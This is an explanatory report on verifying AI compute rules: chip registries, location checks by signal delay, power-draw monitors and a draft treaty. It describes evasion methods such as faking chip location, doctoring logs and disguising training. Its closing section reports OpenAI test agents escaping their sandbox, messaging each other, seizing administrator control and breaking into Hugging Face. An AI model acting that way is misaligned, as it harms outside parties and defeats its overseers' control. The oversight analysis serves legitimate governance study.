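| Customs data | No permission | Unusual chip imports | Make chips at home |
| Financial intelligence | No permission | Large hardware purchases | Use shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | Access | Undeclared chips, suspicious logs | Hide hardware, doctor logs |
| Chip-factory inspections | Access | Number and type of chips made | Hide production lines |
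| Developer inspections | Access | Unauthorised code, staff concerns | Work through an unregistered body |
| Chip location tracking | Rules for chipmakers | Chips that have moved | Fake the location |
| Chip-based reporting | Rules for chipmakers | Forbidden uses | Alter the firmware |

Wasil and colleagues hoped that some methods would detect what others missed. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a site, and failed independently, together they would have an 88% chance. But failures aren't always independent. An underground data centre with its own power station could evade both satellites and monitoring of the electricity grid. Customs records and whistleblowers would add more, because hiding a building doesn't hide its chip purchases or stop its staff from reporting it.

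Governments already use most of the methods that need no permission, but methods built into chips needed more research. The closest precedent for chip-based reporting was a limit that Nvidia put on some graphics cards in 2021 to make them worse at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that physical inspections could often substitute for technology that was not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) based its design on an IAEA framework.

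### The first reporting rules

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

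A cluster too small to be reported could still carry out a run that had to be. At full speed, a cluster at the reporting limit would complete 10^26 operations, the limit for runs, in under 12 days, and a smaller cluster could do so by running longer. The 32,000-chip cluster above could reach only about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so its owner would have had to report the 90-day run but not the cluster. The government would then have had no cluster report to compare with the run report.

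In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, which about 3,200 of the same chips would reach in 90 days. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold or change the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026.

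California returned to 10^26 in a 2025 law, SB 53, and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

All of these rules rely on developers to calculate and report their own training compute. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories reported most plants as just below the pollution limit. An AI developer whose training run comes to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP has a similar incentive to find a counting method that gives 9.9 × 10^24.

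### Better algorithms and compute after training

Even an accurate compute figure may become a poor guide to what a model can do, because algorithms improve and developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement halves every year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, which is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Because chips get cheaper too, the cost would have dropped by about 95%.

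Sastry and colleagues replied that the most capable models would still need the most compute as long as scaling kept working. New abilities would therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies, where regulators could see them and prepare defences before the abilities spread. This is a good reason to watch the largest runs, but watching them does not help much once a danger is known. If a 2023 model could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable 2026 model could too, at a twentieth of the cost.

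The two aims also conflict, because regulators have to keep raising a threshold to cover only the most advanced models, but keep lowering it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. Updating the number regularly, as the EU allows, cannot achieve both. Specialised models make the problem worse, because they can become very good at one task with much less compute. Biden's lower threshold for biological models partly addressed this, but only for a danger that officials had already identified.

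Compute used after the main training run is a separate difficulty. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had been trained further to reason at length before answering and that did better when it had more time to reason. The EU and California both count the further training, but lawmakers cannot count the compute used for reasoning in advance, because the model reasons each time someone uses it. A user who runs a model 1,000 times on a hard problem and keeps the best answer uses 1,000 times the compute of a single run, but the training total stays the same.

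One reply is to use the threshold to decide which models to test, and to base the stricter rules on the test results. That makes an imperfect threshold less harmful, though a dangerous model below it may still go untested. Regulators could also monitor computing capacity in addition to individual training runs, since using a model on a large scale requires chips in data centres too. Sastry and colleagues thought this could show who was able to run AI on the largest scale but would miss small users, especially once a developer had published a model's weights. It would also require a reliable record of who owns the chips, and the international chip registry they discussed in 2024 was still only an idea.

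## AI chips in 2025 and 2026: verifying where they are

A chip registry is useful only if its entries are true, and the companies that sell AI chips often do not know where the chips end up. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. But a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, as Tavenner explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). At each sale, the seller has largely relied on the buyer's own declaration of where the chips will go.

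In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes server companies selling to a buyer who seems legitimate but is in China. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over alleged smuggling to China. The allegation is unproven, and Megaspeed says it obeys export controls and will cooperate, as Infobae reports.

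Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, which researchers extrapolated from known cases. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Nvidia puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. That figure leaves out any chips investigators missed. The true total would be twice the known one if they missed half of the smuggled chips, and ten times as large if they missed 90%.

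An internet address is poor evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips at addresses registered in China, using monitoring software that the chips' owners had left open to the internet. Lava cautioned that the chips could be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China. A smuggler could also hide a chip that is in China by routing its traffic through another country.

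### Measuring distance by signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km:

maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (milliseconds)

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km from Hong Kong. If a trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km, so it can't be in China. A reply over fibre from Hong Kong would take at least 25 milliseconds.

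A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove the delay caused by distance, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from China or from a data centre in Malaysia with a congested network. Congestion only adds time, so the server's operator can send many messages and keep the fastest reply.

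The formula assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a radio link could be up to 750 km away and still reply within 5 milliseconds. For honest replies, by contrast, the calculated maximum is usually well above the true distance, because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond.

CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one building from its neighbour. Verification is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 5 milliseconds could still be in China.

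Satellite positioning (GPS) is more precise, but smugglers can fake its signals, and data centre walls often block them (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives both reasons).

Signal delay alone shows only that some machine is near the landmark server. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Attestation, a statement the device signs cryptographically, prevents this. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Engineers have demonstrated delay measurement combined with attestation on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If a smuggler extracted the key, the computer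 in Kuala Lumpur could again answer for the chip. Signing also adds to the measured delay, which makes the distance estimate less precise.

### Silent chips and the cost of checking them

AI chips cannot respond to delay checks until they are installed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that these checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. A smuggler can divert chips at that stage, and the only sign will be that they never respond. Regulators therefore need a list of which chips should be responding, and from where.

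Location checks also need a rule for missing responses, as the Acid Rain Program has for missing hours of data. Suppose a million exported chips are where they should be, and 0.1% of them miss each day's check because of repairs or network faults. The regulator would receive 1,000 false alarms a day. It could ignore short gaps and investigate when hundreds of chips from one customer miss their checks for weeks, but a smuggler who moved a few at a time might then escape notice.

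CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared signal delay with the alternatives. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only delay checks and physical inspections qualified. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other remote ways of locating a chip were not secure enough. In a video inspection, for example, a customer could stage the scene or generate it with AI.

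They estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than checks by landmark servers. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to the site for every check, whereas a landmark server can repeat its check daily at little extra cost. Still, running more scenarios cannot correct a mistaken assumption they all share, and nobody yet knows how hard smugglers would work to defeat the checks.

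CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* earlier estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though it considers the size of that increase unknowable. It does not expect the checks to stop smuggling, and still recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

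### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, sponsored the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

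The Act would accept site inspections, company attestations or delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Unlike a chip's attestation, a company attestation is a statement by the company, so if the Commerce Department accepted it alone, enforcement would again depend on a self-report.

The committee's text has a similar weakness on inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without making them random or unannounced. A customer who knows the date could bring chips back for the count, much as a state might borrow nuclear material for an inspection. The Commerce Department could prevent this by setting stricter rules. The text gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement.

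In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, in an article published on 12 November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, though never in writing, that they could do what the Act required. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

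Foster sponsors the Act and is recalling a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia had already built software that could use signal delay to show which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025. That makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is technically infeasible. The association has a better case that no such system has been tested on a large scale against determined smugglers.

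By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Act would let the government find out where chips are but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating.

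### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was negotiating the defence bill, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software and use it to show US government auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

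The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program collects data about the chips without changing their settings and sends it to a cloud service. Anyone can read the program's code. The software supports Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips but provides attestation only for the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Auditors therefore have less assurance for older chips, such as the H100, that the data come from the chip named in them.

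Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have moved in two years. Until now, coverage has also depended on customers choosing to install it, which smugglers would not do. The new requirement could change that for neoclouds, but Nvidia has not announced a start date. It also has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

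Nvidia runs the cloud service, so it holds the data. It also earns money from the customers it is checking, a conflict of interest much like that of Gujarat's auditors. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers for any delay-based system. Even then, the customer would control the machines that hold the chips and could disconnect them.

Fleet Intelligence can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are and pass every location check. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two fifths of China's AI computing power. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).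 Enforcing this rule requires records of the data centres' customers, and possibly checks on what the chips compute.

Researchers can sometimes tell from a finished model which type of chip it was trained on. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and the pattern depends partly on the chip. Will Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. His method correctly identified the chip type for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. But the traces do not show where the chips were, so the companies could have rented them abroad.

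### Privacy, security and foreign buyers

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act forbids such features, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as *requiring* a kill switch or other mechanism that hinders a chip.

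A delay check does not need a kill switch, but any added software can have flaws. In October 2026, Lava disclosed that attackers could crash an Nvidia monitoring tool without a password. Lava had found the B300 chips through this tool, which is separate from Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but the case shows that monitoring software can create a security risk and expose details of a customer's hardware.

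The privacy objection depends on what the software collects. A landmark server needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, so a delay check reveals nothing about the customer's data. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* makes this argument. Fleet Intelligence also collects performance data, which could reveal how heavily a company uses its chips. The Center for AI Safety points out that customers whose data centres have no internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

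Foreign buyers may also worry about American control. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that strict US export rules on satellites led foreign manufacturers to build them without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a reasonable warning, but Huawei's sales in China are weak evidence of what buyers elsewhere would do if they had to prove where their Nvidia chips were.

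The government can encourage buyers to prove where their chips are by offering access to chips in return. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Commerce Department already makes one type of export authorisation conditional on the buyer being able to verify that chips have stayed in the approved country, and it accepts delay checks as a possible method.

China has objected to chip tracking since at least July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia's representatives over location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)). Chinese authorities said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their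 Chips* (2025)). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Buyers can check part of that denial by reading Fleet Intelligence's published code, but they can't check the code built into the chip. They have some reason for suspicion, because US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

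## AI training in 2025 and 2026: verifying what the chips do

A chip can pass every location check while being used to train a model that a law or treaty forbids. Checking what a chip computes is harder than checking where it is, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. A nuclear inspector can tell from a sample alone that uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade, but an inspector in a data centre sees the same racks whether they are used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

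Training leaves some physical trace because it draws power in a different pattern from inference, the running of a finished model. But if an agreement allows training up to a certain size, a forbidden run looks the same as a permitted one from minute to minute and differs only in total size. If the agreement bans certain training data, even the total size doesn't reveal a violation. Inspectors therefore have to start with the operator's declaration and test whether it is true and complete.

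### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work matched the operator's description and obeyed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six sources of evidence, or layers, for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspector must trust | Readiness in July 2025 |
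|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models a chip handles | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Basic versions common, but not secure against states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A device that both sides have vetted | Taps and analysis need development |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The sensors, and a secure cluster for repeating declared work | Sensors and analysis need development |
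| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | That someone involved will speak up | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | That accomplices cannot lie undetected | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Agents' reports, intercepted messages, hacked files | The agency that collected the evidence | Already in use |

According to the report, the layers are largely independent, and each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. That seems too optimistic for whistleblowing and interviews, since a project run by a few loyal people could evade both. The technical layers don't depend on staff loyalty, but according to the report, states could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress.

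### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart looked for methods that could be used before that research is finished. Inspectors could establish which chips a data centre holds by visiting, counting them and installing cameras that show whether any are removed. This requires no new technology, whereas a chip that reliably reports its own location needs better protection for its secret key. However, foreign inspectors would be inside a building full of commercial and possibly military secrets.

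Inspectors could also restrict what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling but not the operator's code.

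A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second and sends each in a 200-byte package needs a link of 20 megabytes a second. Training a model the size of GPT-3 across several groups in the ordinary way would require each group to send about 350 gigabytes after every update. Sending that much over the link would take almost five hours, so a run with 100,000 updates would take 55 years.

That margin is shrinking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research showing that developers can spread large-scale training across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 55 years to about 200 days. A slow link between groups also doesn't prevent training within one group. At 40% of their top speed, 128 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months.

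### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s claims it did none this quarter.

Inspectors first count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry, and use seals and cameras to make sure that none come or go between visits. They then work out what the chips could have done, using a formula that IAPS gives for auditing cloud companies:

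compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

At 40% utilisation, the data centre could do 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and the forbidden run would take 3.2% of its chip time. A skilled operator might reach 60% utilisation, and the run would then take only 2.1%. The inspectors therefore have to account for about 98% of chip time. If the limit were 10^25 operations, they could leave a fifth of it unexplained.

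The operator then gives inspectors a log of what each chip did. Suppose it records 90% inference, 7% small training runs and 3% idle time. The time recorded as idle would alone be enough to hide the forbidden run, so inspectors need independent evidence, such as power readings, that those chips were idle.

Inspectors check the declared work by picking log entries at random and repeating them on a cluster that both sides trust, much as in Shavit's scheme. An operator who disguised the run as inference would have to falsify at least 2.1% of the log. If each entry covers one chip for one hour, the log has 21.6 million entries, but inspectors who check about 220 at random have a 99% chance of picking a false one. They would still have to recognise it as false when they repeated the work.

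An entry that looks honest can still overstate how long the work took, which would free chip time for other work. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast the declared work could have run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also uses power readings to derive an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can repeat the declared work and measure the power it needs.

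If all the unverified chip time, including measurement error, comes to less than 2.1%, the claim holds for this data centre and this quarter. But an operator could spread the same run over a year at about 0.5% a quarter, much as a state might divert plutonium a little at a time. It could also split the run between sites. Inspectors would have to carry unverified time forward and add it up across all the operator's data centres, including fairly small ones. They would still depend on intelligence and chip registries to find any undeclared data centres.

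### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

Nuclear inspectors can measure a container of uranium without taking any of it away, but an inspector who sees a model's weights could copy them. The copy would be as good as the original. Operators will therefore resist any inspection that exposes weights, training data or customers' messages.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator must keep the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work produces the recorded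 outputs, without showing the data to the inspector.

A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can check whether the device leaks more than hashes. The device also rewrites the timing and technical headers of ordinary traffic to stop the operator from hiding messages in them. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, so neither has to prove that a chip contains no hidden circuits.

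The sampling takes little work, since 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records, however much traffic there is. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of a forbidden training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Someone would still have to watch the building for other ways out, such as a hidden radio or a disk in a pocket. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

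### Tests in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to test sensors that measure power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and the software still detected at least 99% of the training disguised in three of those ways.

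*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves to detect hidden training. The method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% for one kind of disguise. These readings are also easier to falsify than an outside sensor's, because they come through the operator's own computers.

The closest thing to a prototype came in November, in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 GPU and trained software only on recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of AI training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden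 among inference, typically within three seconds.

The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, and the method would have to improve greatly before inspectors could follow up each alarm. One alarm is far too few for a reliable estimate of the rate, and less than half an hour of the permitted work was inference. Even a correct alarm would mean only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent scientific calculation.

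The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson made them in a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. More seriously, if an operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves.

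Kimpson ran all of these tests on one chip, with a model of 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. He did not test disguises adapted to defeat his software. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a monitor in a working data centre.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use are ready now. Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers and location checks by signal delay need engineering but no fundamental research. The third group, which lacks working prototypes, includes secure counters of operations inside the chip, proofs that a model came from the training run its developer declared, and sealed processors that oversee a chip. Ansari rates three ideas as at least partly speculative: a lock that prevents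 a training run from starting until several governments have signed for it, a limit built into chips on how fast they can exchange data, and disabling chips remotely. Ansari considers remote disabling speculative for political reasons, although the technology also needs more research.

The methods that would matter most for a treaty are therefore mostly the least mature. Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. They consider the highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". It includes short-notice inspections, taking sample chips apart and continuous monitoring for deception.

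The ratings date from April 2026 and rest on published research, so they can quickly become outdated. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could fool software that identifies training. Laboratory studies have since begun to test this, but on too small a scale to change the rating much.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how long it would take. Many of the tools measure nuclear material and have no direct equivalent, but those that collect and compare information transfer more easily.

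Krawec discusses three measures in detail. The first is an AI version of the IAEA's database of news, scientific papers and company announcements, which is updated by software twice a day and checked by analysts. She rates this highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a medium feasibility rating to voluntary reports by developers, which would extend the technical documents that companies already publish about their models. She gives a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre because it would require an international body with the power to demand one.

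Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would prove. A database of press releases is easy to build but would probably miss a secret training run. To check the 10,000-chip data centre, inspectors would first need the inventory, which she rates low.

### A draft treaty and its critics

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would depend on this kind of verification. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much more capable than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

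The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

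Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so the chip limit fits the ban well. But the same chips would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so the coalition would have to rely largely on owners to ask for approval. Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check compliance with that ban through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

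Critics object to how much power this would give governments. Ansari notes that closer monitoring can expose private information, and that countries that import chips may resist rules that leave the United States in control of the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that superintelligence would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because anyone who doubts it would see decades of inspections and banned research with very little benefit.

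Others doubt that the regime could work at all. Ansari describes Mueller's view that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computers. This overstates the problem for now, because the largest models still need thousands of specialised chips, and the decentralised training runs that Ansari cites had reached only 10 billion parameters. The objection will become more convincing if decentralised methods can train models as large as those trained on specialised clusters.

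Ansari also answers the objection that a determined state could break into any chip. Breaking into thousands would be very expensive, so inspectors need only ensure that tampering leaves evidence. But this argument does not cover a flaw built into every chip at the factory.

Governments could fund the technology before they agree on any rules. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now would make later agreements easier by lowering their cost and easing security concerns. Long development times also support starting early. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so if serious work began at the end of 2026, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues warn against delay, because chips will spread and governments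 may build secret data centres in the meantime. The two positions are compatible, since inspectors could start counting chips while engineers develop better sensors.

As far as officials have said publicly, the talks between the United States and China have not taken up verification, and nothing they have described would let either country check what the other is training. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI at a summit in September 2026. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents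 and the spread of weapons capabilities as possible topics.

Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. As of 17 November, the first talks were still due that month, and officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, which means any warning would begin as a company's self-report.

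## AI agent incidents in 2026: what the logs showed

In 2026, two leading AI developers were slow to notice what their own AI agents had done during testing, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and using other software. A computer can record every command an agent runs, so agents should be easier to monitor than truck drivers or chimneys. The incidents are evidence of whether the companies kept such records and whether anyone read them.

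### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, one of them a prototype it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some of the agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July, looking for a way to pass the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

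Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring software, a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew by then that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

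OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but it was about agents tampering with OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. It identified its own agents nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement, but only about a day after staff began following up the alert.

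OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. In May, its agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared system, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared system, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the system with new restrictions and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

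Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the messages at the time. NRC inspectors had also failed to connect the warning signs at Davis-Besse.

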